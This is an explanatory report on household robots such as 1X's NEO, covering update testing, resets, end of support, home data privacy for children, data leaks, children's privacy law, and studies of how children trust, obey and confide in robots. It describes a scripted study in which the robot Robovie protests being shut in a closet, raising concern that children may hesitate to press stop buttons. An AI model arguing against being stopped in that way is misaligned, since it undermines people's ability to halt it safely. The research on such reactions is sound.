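Diagnostic software can analyse the same stored scans after every update, but a household robot needs new physical runs because its movements change what happens next. Housework is also much broader than reading one kind of scan. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, while a weekly update to a household robot's model might affect laundry, dishes and walking at once. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses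 that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

A household version of the plan could work if it let the robot improve at chores but kept the safety requirements fixed. The maker could retrain the model for any listed chore, as long as every version passed the 300-run test with the toddler dummy. That test is short enough to run weekly, but it cannot rule out rarer failures, so the maker would still need to release each version in stages. The plan would not cover lifting a baby, handling medicines, fitting a stronger hand or starting to train the weights inside the home, so any of these would require a new assessment.

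Someone other than the maker would also need to approve the plan and check that the maker follows it. Who could do this depends partly on how the law treats changes made after sale. The EU's AI Act has an exemption for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

### Notice, delay and reset

Families need to know how an update will change the robot's behaviour. A notice should say "The robot can now open the fridge and will carry cups faster" rather than "Improved manipulation", so that parents know what to watch for. Medical devices are a poor model for these notices. Eglovitch reports that, among devices whose plans covered notification, 70% used changes to labels or instructions and 33% used notices on the device's interface. A babysitter will not read a revised manual, so a household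 robot should also announce important changes aloud or show them on its body.

The FDA's 2024 guidance asks makers whether users can opt out of an update or review its new labelling first. OxeFit's *XP1 3.11 Release Notes* describe a home and gym exercise machine that lets users postpone an update for up to 24 hours and requires an administrator's code after five postponements. A family with a newborn might reasonably want to wait several weeks before installing an update that changes how its robot walks.

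An unlimited right to refuse updates, however, would slow testing and could leave dangerous faults unrepaired. If 1,000 robots were split evenly between four versions, each version would need 30 days, rather than seven and a half, to reach 30,000 hours of use. A reasonable compromise would let families refuse new abilities indefinitely, but make the robot stop the affected activity if they refuse an urgent safety fix. The maker should supply the two kinds of update separately, so that a parent does not have to accept a new cooking feature to get a brake repair.

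The robot should offer more than one kind of reset. A parent may want to delete one bad habit without losing everything else the robot has learned, while someone selling the robot needs to erase all its memory of the family. A full reset also deletes useful restrictions, such as a rule to stay away from a grandfather's breathing tube. After a full reset, the robot should ask an adult to confirm which people, places and objects need special care before it moves again.

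### What robot makers have published

A brief search found no account from 1X of how it tests a new model before sending it to NEO, though the company may still test updates thoroughly. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes the touch sensing and force control in NEO's hands but says the robot still needs reliable autonomy. Improvements in autonomy would probably reach customers through software updates, so how 1X tests them matters to buyers.

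Google DeepMind has published safety scores for Gemini Robotics ER 2 and the previous version. These are useful evidence about a change in the model, but they do not cover a particular household robot with its own motors, filter and memory. Figure's home trial tested complete robots on chores, but did not measure whether an update preserved safeguards.

A maker could publish a short release report with each material update. It would list the changed behaviours, the number of safety runs and failures, the hours in real homes, and the results for the original and previous versions. It would also report how many candidate models failed before one passed. The maker could publish all of this without revealing the model's weights or training data.

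### When the maker stops support

A company may stop supporting a robot, or go out of business, while families are still using it. If planning runs on the company's servers, the robot may lose most of its abilities when they shut down. If everything runs on the robot, it may keep working, but nobody will fix newly discovered faults or adjust the software as its joints wear. A child attached to a companion robot may also be distressed when it stops responding.

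The maker should set a minimum support period and design the robot to remain safe after it ends. Braking, force limits and a controlled stop must work without a server or subscription. A final update should turn off remote access and any learning that depends on the maker's checks, but the family should still be able to delete memories and add restrictions. On a legged humanoid, the update may also have to disable walking, since the robot could fall on someone if its balance deteriorates. The maker should disclose the support period before sale because a family could be left with a $20,000 robot that no longer walks.

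## What a robot records in the home and who receives it

Fleet learning, shadow trials and monitoring updates all need data from people's homes. Some of this data reveals little about the family, such as how hard a gripper presses on a cup. But the cameras the robot uses to find the cup also film the person holding it, who may be a child.

1X lists two 8.85-megapixel cameras for NEO, each running at 90 frames a second. Together they produce nearly 5 gigabytes of uncompressed video a second, far more than a home connection can upload. Compressed to 10 megabits a second, roughly the rate of a good video stream, an hour of footage takes up 4.5 gigabytes, which many households could easily send. The data that leaves the house therefore depends mainly on what the maker chooses to collect.

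### From the camera to the training set

A US product-liability and privacy litigator, writing for Mondaq in 2026, says a humanoid at home can collect video of every room it enters, voices, a 3D floor plan, daily routines, faces and the way people walk. The combination reveals more than any single item. A map shows which bedroom is small, a microphone picks up a name, a camera records a school jumper, and recording times show when the child is home alone. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, point out that a robot's data is linked to one person from the start, which is not necessarily true of data from separate smart-home devices.

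The table follows the data through a typical system. Not every robot uses every stage.

| Stage | Who can see or hear the data | What it can reveal about a child |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing on the robot | Nobody, if the robot discards it at once | Face, voice, height, gait |
| Maps and memory | Anyone with the family's app, or a later owner after an incomplete reset | Name, birthday, bedroom, bedtime |
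| Maker's servers | Authorised staff and contractors, police with a warrant, intruders | When the child is at home, and with whom |
| Teleoperation | The operator and any supervisor | Whatever the child is doing at that moment |
| Labelling | Workers who mark what the recordings contain | The same scenes, as images a worker can copy |
| Training set | Engineers and any partner companies | Habits and development over months or years |
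| Trained model | Nobody directly | Usually little, unless the model has memorised a recording |

A robot has to analyse conversations that are not meant for it to tell whether someone is addressing it. The privacy question is whether it keeps any sound or transcript after that check. NEO's memory is meant to last, since Oitzman (2025) reports in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* that it covers things like birthdays, appointments and progress in language lessons.

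People in the family can also use the robot to watch one another. According to 1X's product page, owners can monitor NEO through an app and pilot it "from anywhere in the world" with a virtual-reality device. A parent could use these tools to follow a teenager around the house, and a former partner who still has the password could use them to watch the household. Bell and colleagues interviewed one person who feared that others could use a robot to harass her.

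Coacci (2025) reports in *Not even blue-collar jobs are safe from automation* that Børnich argues a robot with a remote operator is safer than a human cleaner because 1X monitors all its operators. Monitoring may well deter misconduct, but a supervisor who checks an operator's work may also see the family.

The end of teleoperation would not end collection, since 1X says that NEO can now gather its own training data without an operator.

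### What 1X has told its customers

The published documents contain little about the robot's recordings. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before orders opened, covers contact details, payments, cookies and browsing, but does not mention the robot's cameras, microphones or maps. Its paragraph on children states only that the website is not directed to them and that 1X does not knowingly collect their information. 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025) require buyers to confirm that they have read this policy and consent to it. Customers see the full terms of sale only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase. Those terms may include more about recordings, and 1X may have replaced the policy since.

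The policy gives no retention period in days or months. It says that how long 1X keeps personal information depends on criteria such as how long it "remains relevant", and that 1X may sell or transfer the information in a merger or bankruptcy. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, which covers the company's four-legged robot, is more specific. In it, the company promises to delete cloud service customers' data within 10 days of the account's deactivation. The notice also states that owners can inspect performance metrics but only the company's technicians can read service logs. Spot is mainly a workplace robot, but makers of home robots could be equally precise.

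In answers to common questions quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X says that data from real tasks improves NEO's abilities and safety, that it neither sells this data nor builds profiles from it, and that customers can opt out. According to Shapiro's *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches* (2025), a weak source written with help from ChatGPT, the company also says that NEO works locally by default, sends limited sensor data to servers only to fulfil a specific request, and that this data "isn't stored". If both accounts are right, 1X must handle training data separately from data used to answer requests, and a family would need to know which recordings are used for which purpose.

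Coacci reports that 1X has initially excluded households with young children from its early adopter programme for physical safety reasons. This also keeps many children out of the early recordings, though a robot could still record a grandchild who comes to stay.

### How far the privacy controls reach

1X promises to blur people so that the operator cannot see them, according to The Jerusalem Post. Software must detect a face before blurring it. If it detects a child's face in 99% of frames, a minute of video at 30 frames a second still contains 18 frames with the face visible. Blurring also leaves the child's voice, school uniform and the name on the bedroom door. Even if the operator's view is blurred, the stored copy may not be.

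1X says the robot will blur anyone who doesn't want to appear on video. To blur only some people, the robot has to recognise them, which may mean storing a template of the face they wanted to hide. Blurring every face by default would be simpler. Blurring whole bodies would be a mistake, however, because an operator moving a 30 kg robot needs to see where the toddler is.

Reports differ on what a no-go zone does. Oitzman describes areas that the robot will never enter, while according to other reports, 1X promises that the robot will not enter them under remote control. In the second case, a robot working by itself could still film a child's bedroom. Even a strict zone limits only where the robot stands, so a wide-angle camera in the hallway can still see through an open bathroom door, and microphones can pick up voices from the next room. It would be better to require the robot to discard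 any part of an image that shows a no-go area before storing or sending it.

Owners set the times when operators may connect. Shapiro reports that owners must also consent to each session and can end it at any time, and that the rings around NEO's ears change colour while an operator is connected. These controls are useful, but only the owner has them. A babysitter may not know what the coloured rings mean, and a six-year-old won't unless someone explains. More of the people in the room would understand a spoken announcement that a person is now looking through the cameras, and the robot could repeat it when someone new comes in.

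Processing on the robot gives stronger protection than any of these, because a labeller cannot copy a picture that never left the house. The data still sits on a machine that a family may sell or send for repair, or that may be stolen, so the storage must be encrypted and a reset must erase it. Families also cannot easily check that processing is local. Switching off the Wi-Fi is not enough to test a robot like NEO, because it could still send data over its 5G connection. An independent laboratory could measure what the robot transmits over both connections while it performs a fixed set of chores with sharing turned off.

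The value of the opt-out depends on what the family loses by using it. Børnich presents privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data its owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. He adds that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 does so because they are "okay with that social contract". An adult living alone can reasonably accept those terms, but a parent who accepts them is also deciding for the children.

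### Why deleting a recording leaves its effect on the model

Training adjusts a model's weights a little for each recording or batch of recordings. After three recordings x₁, x₂ and x₃, the weights are

θ₃ = θ₀ − η [g(x₁; θ₀) + g(x₂; θ₁) + g(x₃; θ₂)]

Here θ₀ is the starting set of weights, η controls the size of each step, and g is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on that recording. If x₂ shows a child taking a cup from a low drawer and the parents delete the video, the file disappears but θ₃ does not change.

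Engineers cannot remove the video's influence by subtracting the second term. The third step started from θ₂, which the child's video had already changed, so g(x₃; θ₂) would have been different without it. After a million more steps, x₂ has influenced all of them. To remove that influence exactly, the maker has to return to weights saved before the model saw the video and repeat the later training without it. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer whom TechRadar interviewed, calls training on sensitive data "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

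Some methods take less computation than full retraining, but each has drawbacks. A maker can split its data into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their outputs. To delete a recording, it then retrains only one model, about 5% of the work, but each model learns from less data. Other methods adjust the finished weights to reduce a recording's influence, though it is hard to prove that none remains. With fleet learning, the maker must also send the corrected model to every robot that has the old one.

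The remaining effect of a single kitchen video is usually tiny, and a policy that outputs joint movements cannot readily reproduce a child's face. The risk is greater with models that generate text or video, such as a robot's language model. Bell and colleagues note that such systems can memorise sensitive information in training and expose it to other users.

The easiest solution is to delay training. If a maker kept new recordings out of its training sets for 30 days, parents would have that time to delete a video before any model was trained on it. Deletion would also have to cover the copies at labelling companies and anything the system derived from the video, such as a transcript, a map or an entry in the robot's memory.

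### Recordings that reached strangers

In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that pictures taken inside homes by test versions of the Roomba J7 robot vacuum had ended up in private social media groups. Guo obtained 15 of them, all from 2020. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor, with the face visible. The vacuums' maker, iRobot, had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted them. iRobot said that the vacuums were development models it never sold, and that the people using them were employees or paid volunteers who had signed agreements. The leak required no break-in, because the workers received the pictures through the ordinary process of making training data. An adult's signature on such an agreement does not mean that the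 child had also agreed.

In May 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, Australia's ABC News reported that October. In one Minnesota home, a stranger shouted racist abuse through the vacuum's speaker in front of the owner's family. The family might never have noticed an intruder who only watched. Security researchers had already warned of weaknesses in how the company protected its robots' cameras.

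Andy Greenberg reported in *WIRED* in January 2026 that Bondu, which makes an AI plush toy, had left more than 50,000 transcripts of the toy's chats with children open to outsiders. Two security researchers found that the company's web portal did not properly check who was allowed to read them. The portal also showed the children's names and birth dates and their relatives' names. Bondu closed the portal soon after the researchers contacted it, restored it with proper checks, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had gained access. Deleting only the audio would not have protected these children, because the transcripts would have remained. Children confide in such toys, so a transcript can be more revealing than a picture.

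A maker can reduce all three risks by keeping less data, but each also needs its own safeguard. Software should remove people from images before labellers receive them, and labellers should view the images on systems that make copying difficult. A robot's camera should have a physical shutter, which works even if an intruder controls the software. Someone independent of the maker should test its servers before any child talks to the toy. Børnich accepts that some risk of a security breach always remains, according to The Jerusalem Post.

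### What users and bystanders expect

Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 adults in the United States in March and April 2024 about social robots, a category close to companion robots. All the participants owned a smart-home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers combined the features of five robots on sale, including Amazon's Astro, into one specification and told participants that a company wanted feedback on it, a deception they later revealed. The interviews covered seven scenarios: buying the robot for oneself, a child, an older relative or the whole household, and using it for education, medical care or therapy. The interviewers did not mention privacy until the last part, to see whether people would raise it themselves.

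Most participants had little or no concern about a robot for themselves, but most raised at least one privacy or security concern about a robot for a child. ("Most" in the study means 55 to 75%, or 11 to 14 people.) One mother worried that the camera would catch her daughter getting changed. Those concerned about children most often asked for parental control, and one participant wanted the robot to ask permission each time it used a child's image. A few expected to be able to review and delete recordings or cover the sensors. Only a few worried about the robot's movement and mapping, and nobody mentioned that a model might memorise what it learned from them.

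Some participants also assumed protection they would not have. One expected US health privacy law to cover a robot used for medical purposes, but that law applies only if an organization such as a hospital or health insurer provides the robot. Others disliked data collection but saw it as inevitable, so their acceptance is poor evidence of consent.

The study shows what kinds of concern exist, but 19 interviews cannot show how common they are in the population. The participants were mostly highly educated, and few had experience of such robots. The researchers did not interview children or ask older people about their own use. Participants considered the scenarios in a fixed order, so earlier ones may have influenced later answers.

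TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about NEO learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 47% were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 39% called the training awful and a breach of privacy, and fewer than 6% were happy for NEO to train in their homes. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not reflect buyers in general.

Bystanders are harder to study because they usually haven't thought about the robot until they meet it. A few of Bell and colleagues' participants raised concerns on bystanders' behalf. One man, for example, thought a robot might make his roommate uncomfortable. The researchers also cite an earlier survey of US adults, 80% of them parents, who worried more about guests and children because these groups may be less aware of the risks.

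Asking a parent's permission for every image of a child would probably fail. If the robot met a child 100 times a day, the parent would soon approve every request without reading it. It would be more meaningful for parents to decide once for each purpose: finding the way around, remembering the family, remote help, and training the maker's models. Guests need a different safeguard, since a grandmother can hardly refuse to be filmed if refusing means not seeing her grandchildren. A guest mode could stop the robot from storing faces, voices or video whenever it detects someone outside the household. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice*, written for people who meet the company's robot at events, is a partial model. It lists what the sensors may capture and states that the robot avoids keeping identifying information by default.

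### Children's data and the law

In the United States, the main federal rule is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. It requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed to children and to other services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's data. A talking toy clearly falls under the rule, but a general housework robot may do so only once its maker knows that a child is using it.

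The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Four of them matter for robots:

- Personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, face templates and gait patterns.
- A company needs separate parental consent to pass a child's data to another company, unless the service cannot work without it. The FTC's explanation says that training AI does not count as such a need.
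- A company may not keep the data indefinitely and must publish a retention policy.
- It must have a written security programme for children's data.

The rule also lets a service record a child's voice without prior consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and then deletes it immediately. This exception doesn't cover a toy that also uses the recording to store information about the child.

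Bell and colleagues argue that COPPA covers data collected *from* children but not data collected *about* them, so a robot could gather a good deal about a child who never speaks to it. The Mondaq article says more broadly that passive collection from children also requires consent. Both readings can fit the text, since passive collection can still be collection from a child. It is unclear whether a toddler who crawls past a camera is "using" the robot, a question that did not arise under older rules for websites.

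State laws fill part of the gap. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric identifiers from anyone, including adult guests and children, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The law can affect which robots reach the market. According to TechRadar, Sony did not sell its AIBO robot dog in Illinois because of the robot's face recognition.

The FTC has begun enforcement against robot toy makers. In September 2025 it announced a case against Apitor, which sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. The government alleged that Apitor's app let a third party in China collect children's precise location without their parents' consent. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, suspended because the company could not pay. The data came from a phone app, so the case does not settle how the FTC would treat cameras and microphones in a moving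 robot. In 2022 the FTC also required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built from data that its app had unlawfully collected from children, a remedy that bears directly on trained models.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a wider definition that covers data about any identifiable person, so it protects a child who only walked past the robot as well as one who spoke to it. The company needs a legal basis for each use of the data, must collect no more than the purpose requires, and must make the protective settings the default. Where it relies on a child's consent to an online service, a parent must give or authorise that consent if the child is under 16, though a country may lower that age to as low as 13. These rules will matter to 1X if it follows its plan to sell outside the United States from 2027.

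The GDPR does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity", so a father who uses the robot to film a birthday party does not have to give his guests a privacy notice. The maker is still responsible under the GDPR for what it does with the same video. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the household exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A robot that records a shared stairwell might fall outside the exemption for the same reason. The exemption also may not cover a family that uses a robot to monitor a paid carer.

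Under European law, the maker therefore cannot treat the buyer's agreement as a guest's consent. It has to justify recording the guest on some other ground or avoid keeping the recording.

### Learning from homes while collecting less

Børnich argues for collecting varied data from homes partly on safety grounds. Leaving children out of the data entirely could make the robot worse at noticing them. A family that refuses all recording may benefit from the recordings of families that agreed.

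A robot maker may not need continuous video from every customer to train its robots. Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* lists other sources of training data, including gloves that record people doing chores, internet videos and simulation. Paid families who understand the arrangement could supply scenes with children, and the maker could supervise them more closely than it can supervise thousands of customers. An older 1X post, *Data Collection for Embodied Learning and Smart Behavior*, ranks the quality of data above its quantity, which favours a small number of well-chosen recordings over a constant stream.

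Companion robots create an incentive to collect more data, because a robotic pet that is active all day can turn idle time into training data. Menik and Jayalath see this as an advantage, but they also call for research on collecting less, processing data on the device and protecting bystanders. They leave open how long a robot should keep what it senses. For a child's pet robot, these questions need answers before sale, because the data would come from the child's time at home.

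As a compromise, the robot could continually overwrite its video and save a short clip only when something goes wrong, such as an unexpected contact or an action that the safety filter blocked. If this happened five times a day and each clip lasted a minute, the robot would keep five minutes of video, or about 2% of NEO's four-hour battery run. The clips would stay encrypted on the robot until a parent watched them and chose whether to send them. The maker would still receive force readings and counts of blocked actions, which reveal much less about the family.

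This would still miss hazards that the robot does not recognise, so the maker would also need reports from families and recordings from its paid test homes. The robot would also learn ordinary chores more slowly. That seems acceptable in a home with children, provided that families who share nothing still receive every safety update. Otherwise parents would have to give up a child's privacy to keep the child physically safe.

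## How children trust, obey and become attached to robots

A child's beliefs about a robot partly determine what the child tells it and whether the child obeys it. A child who thinks a robot is frightened may approach to comfort it when they should keep away. A child who thinks it knows everything may not check with a parent.

### Alive, not alive or in between

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, met Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. For about 15 minutes, the robot talked to each child about coral, asked for help with a ball in its path, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. A second experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn in the game and put it in a closet. On the way, the robot protested that this was unfair and said it was scared of being alone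 in the dark. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout, but 81% of the children rejected that idea when an interviewer suggested it.

In a 50-minute interview afterwards, the children gave these answers:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
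| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Robovie was right to call it unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |

With 30 children in each group, the margin of error is up to 18 percentage points, so the differences between the 9- and 12-year-olds mean little. The drop at 15 is more reliable because it also appeared when Kahn and colleagues combined many answers into overall scores.

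The children judged the robot differently from both a person and a broom. Nearly all (98%) thought it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, compared with 54% for the robot, and all of them thought it was fine to put a broom there. When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes and 48% said no. The rest would not choose, and some called it half living.

These answers depend on the script, in which the robot claimed to have feelings. Children would probably answer differently about a robot vacuum that never speaks. But children can care about a robot that doesn't talk. In an earlier experiment that Kahn and colleagues describe, 76% of children gave the robot dog AIBO some moral standing, compared with 86% for a live dog. Some of those children may have meant only that throwing away an expensive machine is wasteful.

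In a study of children aged 4 to 7, the younger ones were more likely to say that a robot was like a person, had feelings and could think for itself (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024, *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*).

The way a maker describes a robot may also affect how much children like and trust it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 95 American children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four small humanoids that differed only in colour. The researchers described one as able to think, one as able to feel emotions, one as having bodily sensations such as hunger, and one as having none of these. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children's wish to be friends averaged 1.2 for the last robot and between 2.2 and 2.4 for the others. In another experiment, children trusted the robot described as thinking over the one described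 as feeling on factual questions, but not on social ones. The children never met the robots, so the effect might fade with use.

Some children are afraid of robots. *Creepiness Creeps In* reports that unease about humanlike robots develops during childhood and depends on whether the child thinks the robot has a humanlike mind. Lancaster University's *It's kind of weird talking to a sphere* describes children who considered a humanlike robot intelligent but worried that it might turn on them. A robot's claims about its feelings could therefore attract a six-year-old but frighten an older brother or sister.

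In the Robovie sessions, the robot complimented each child on their orange shoes, although the shoes were not orange, and 58% of the children did not correct it. Of those, 37% said they had wanted to be polite or found the moment awkward. A child who is too polite to correct a robot about shoes may also say nothing when it grips too hard. The closet scene raises a similar concern about stop buttons, because a nine-year-old who agrees with a pleading robot that stopping it is unfair may hesitate to press the button.

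### Repeating a robot's wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors in 32% of those rounds, although the right answer was obvious. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in *Children conform, adults resist*, using three Nao robots (humanoids 58 cm tall) instead of actors. The robots answered first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line.

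Of 60 adults, 20 answered alone, 20 with three other people and 20 with the robots. The other people led adults to give wrong answers, but the robots did not. Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a British primary school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer, compared with about half if the mistakes had been random. The children's accuracy did not fall in the rounds where the robots were right, so distraction alone does not explain the errors.

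The effect is real but modest. A drop of 12 percentage points over 12 rounds is between one and two extra mistakes per child. The experiment had no group of children who answered alongside other children, so it cannot show whether robots influence a child more than classmates do. The experimenter also treated the robots as fellow participants and called them by name, so the children may have been deferring to the adult. Vollmer and colleagues reply that such deference would still matter, since robots usually belong to someone and can carry that person's authority. That seems right for a home, where a child may assume that a robot their parents bought speaks for their parents.

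A family is also unlikely to own three robots that agree, and this experiment doesn't show how much pressure one robot exerts. Asch found that a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity. If that holds for robots, a child with a sceptical sibling nearby is better protected than one alone with the robot.

### Whether children stop trusting a robot that errs

Vollmer and colleagues tested *normative* influence, in which someone who can see the right answer goes along with the group anyway. More often, a child asks a robot a question because they don't know the answer. The robot then has *informational* influence, and the child has to judge how reliable it is.

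Flanagan and colleagues tested this online with 168 children and 168 adults. Each person played a word game with either a Nao robot or a young woman, both on video. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object, and the player then chose a name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong answer, the partner admitted a mistake, admitted it and apologised, or gloated about having given the wrong name.

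In the first round, before they knew anything about their partner, 62% of the children followed the robot and 61% followed the woman, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. After the partner's first error, 57% to 68% of the children in each group still took the next suggestion. By the eighth round, no more than a quarter did. Older children were less trusting than both younger children and adults.

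This finding is compatible with the experiment with the lines, in which children gave in to robots and adults did not, because the two tasks are different. A child can doubt what a robot knows and still find it hard to disagree aloud with three robots in the same room. The settings also differed. Flanagan and colleagues' robot was on a screen and could not look at the child.

The children in the word game lost trust quickly because a buzzer immediately signaled that the answer was wrong. Children at home get no such signal. If a robot answers 20 questions a day for a child and 1% of the answers are wrong, the child hears a wrong one about every five days and may never find out. Some mistakes, such as calling a poisonous berry edible, are too dangerous to learn from.

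Apologies can lead children to trust a robot too much. Children aged 6 and 7 kept more trust in a robot that apologised than in a woman who did the same. The odds that they followed the robot were about 3.3 times as high, though the 95% range runs from 1.1 to 10.2. The robot kept giving wrong answers after each apology, so the extra trust was undeserved. A maker that wants to keep customers has a reason to program charming apologies, but a safe robot should say that it is unsure before the child acts. Flanagan and colleagues cite evidence that preschoolers continue to trust people who admit not knowing some things. If the same applies to robots, a robot could admit uncertainty without losing the child's trust.

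Other experiments agree that children take account of a robot's record, but not on whether they prefer robots to people:

- Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. They trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate adults. After errors, the younger children trusted the robot less than the person, while the older ones treated both alike.
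- Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a person naming objects. When both had been reliable, the children leaned towards the robot.
- In a study that Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, summarises, five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot over an incompetent person, and three-year-olds had no preference. It made no difference whether the robot looked like a human or a truck.
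- *Shall I Trust You?* describes a trust game played in person, in which three-year-olds at first trusted the human more readily and seven-year-olds generally trusted the robot more.

The differences probably come partly from the tasks, so no age offers a safe cut-off. Stower and colleagues report that children tended to see an unreliable person as acting on purpose, but not an unreliable robot. A robot's mistake did not necessarily make children less keen to play with it, so a child's favourite robot can still be a poor source of advice.

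### Telling a robot secrets

More than half of the children who met Robovie said they could trust it with a secret. This is only what they said they would do, but professionals have taken seriously the possibility that children would confide in a robot. *Potential Applications of Social Robots in Robot-Assisted Interventions for Social Anxiety*, a 2022 review, describes studies in which robots interviewed children about bullying or tested their memory as eyewitnesses. The researchers hoped that children would find a robot less judgemental than an unfamiliar adult. In those interviews, the robot serves as a go-between for a trained person, but a companion robot in a bedroom may operate without one.

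Sharing personal details also strengthens the bond. In *Getting acquainted*, a child and a robot took turns telling each other about themselves, and most children were in a better mood afterwards. The intimacy of the disclosures mattered more than their number, much as it does between two people. But a robot has no childhood or private worries, so any it describes are invented. Mutual disclosure is therefore an effective but questionable way to win a child's affection.

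The evidence from repeated conversations comes from adults. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a robot ten times over five weeks. They told it more about themselves as time went on and said they felt less lonely. The same paper cites an earlier finding that people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people disclosed more to a robot when they were stressed, lonely or in a low mood. If children behave similarly, those with the most sensitive things to say may tell a robot the most.

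People keep robots' secrets too. In *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (2015), a sociable robot called Robovie confided a failing of its own to adults. Of the 81 participants, 59% did not reveal it when the experimenter asked them directly. Safety requirements should prohibit robots from asking a child to hide something from a parent, without waiting for a similar experiment with six-year-olds.

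Deciding what a robot should do with a child's secret is harder. Children may think that what they whisper to a plush toy stays with the toy, but the transcripts that Bondu left exposed show that it may not. Giving parents access to everything would protect a child who has met a dangerous stranger, but it could endanger one who says that a parent hits them. A robot should at least tell a child early and often, in simple words, that other people may hear what they say. If a child discloses abuse, the robot should also name someone outside the home who can help, and its maker needs trained staff for urgent cases. None of these experiments tested how well such a system would work.

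### What happens over days and weeks at home

Single sessions cannot show whether a robot's influence lasts. ISPR's *Yale study* (2018) notes that children often lose interest in robots by the third or fourth day. The experiment it describes, reported in *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018), lasted 30 days. Twelve autistic children aged 6 to 12 each had a prototype of Jibo, a tabletop robot, at home. For half an hour a day, the robot told a story and then guided the child and a caregiver through touchscreen games about emotions, other people's points of view and putting things in order.

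The robot ran without an operator and adjusted most of the games to the child. A child who got more than 75% of answers right moved up a level, and one who got less than 25% right moved down. Average playing time fell only slightly, from 27 minutes in the first five sessions to 25 in the last five. The families had agreed to daily sessions, so playing time partly reflects compliance, but the caregivers did not find the children harder to engage as the month went on.

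The main test was of *joint attention*, the ability to follow what another person is looking at or interested in. A researcher tested each child without the robot. Nine children had usable results at all four points:

| When | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| First day with the robot | 15.7 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.9 |
| 30 days after the robot left | 18.2 |

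The scores were not rising before the robot came, which suggests that something about the month helped. About half the gain remained a month later, but with so few children, that remaining gain could have been chance. The experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the robot from that of the games, practice at the test or half an hour a day with an attentive adult. It is still the best evidence that a home robot can teach a child something they use with people. It supports using a robot to bring a child and a parent together, with the parent in the room, but not to keep a child company when they are alone.

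Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots for Families*, lent a robot to eight American families with children aged roughly 7 to 14. The robot, called Temi, has wheels and a face on a screen, and it stayed for four days. It drove to places such as the dining table, took a picture, and used a vision-language model to determine whether a reminder was due. The families received 77 reminders in total on topics such as bedtime, homework and screen time, ranging from 2 in one home to 25 in another.

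Parents liked having the robot nag their children for them, and several thought their children accepted reminders better from it. The children did not always obey. One boy told the robot to shut up when it announced bedtime. Another spent most of his screen time upstairs, where the robot could not go, possibly to avoid its reminders. A third said the robot could not punish him "unless it tells my parents". The robot also mistakenly told a boy who was reading a book to limit his screen time, and gave a daughter a reminder meant for her mother.

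Children who accept a robot's wrong answer about a line may still refuse its correct instruction to go to bed, because obeying means giving up something they want. Designers therefore cannot rely on a robot's spoken warning to keep a child away from hot tea, and a child may also believe the robot if it mistakenly says the tea is cool.

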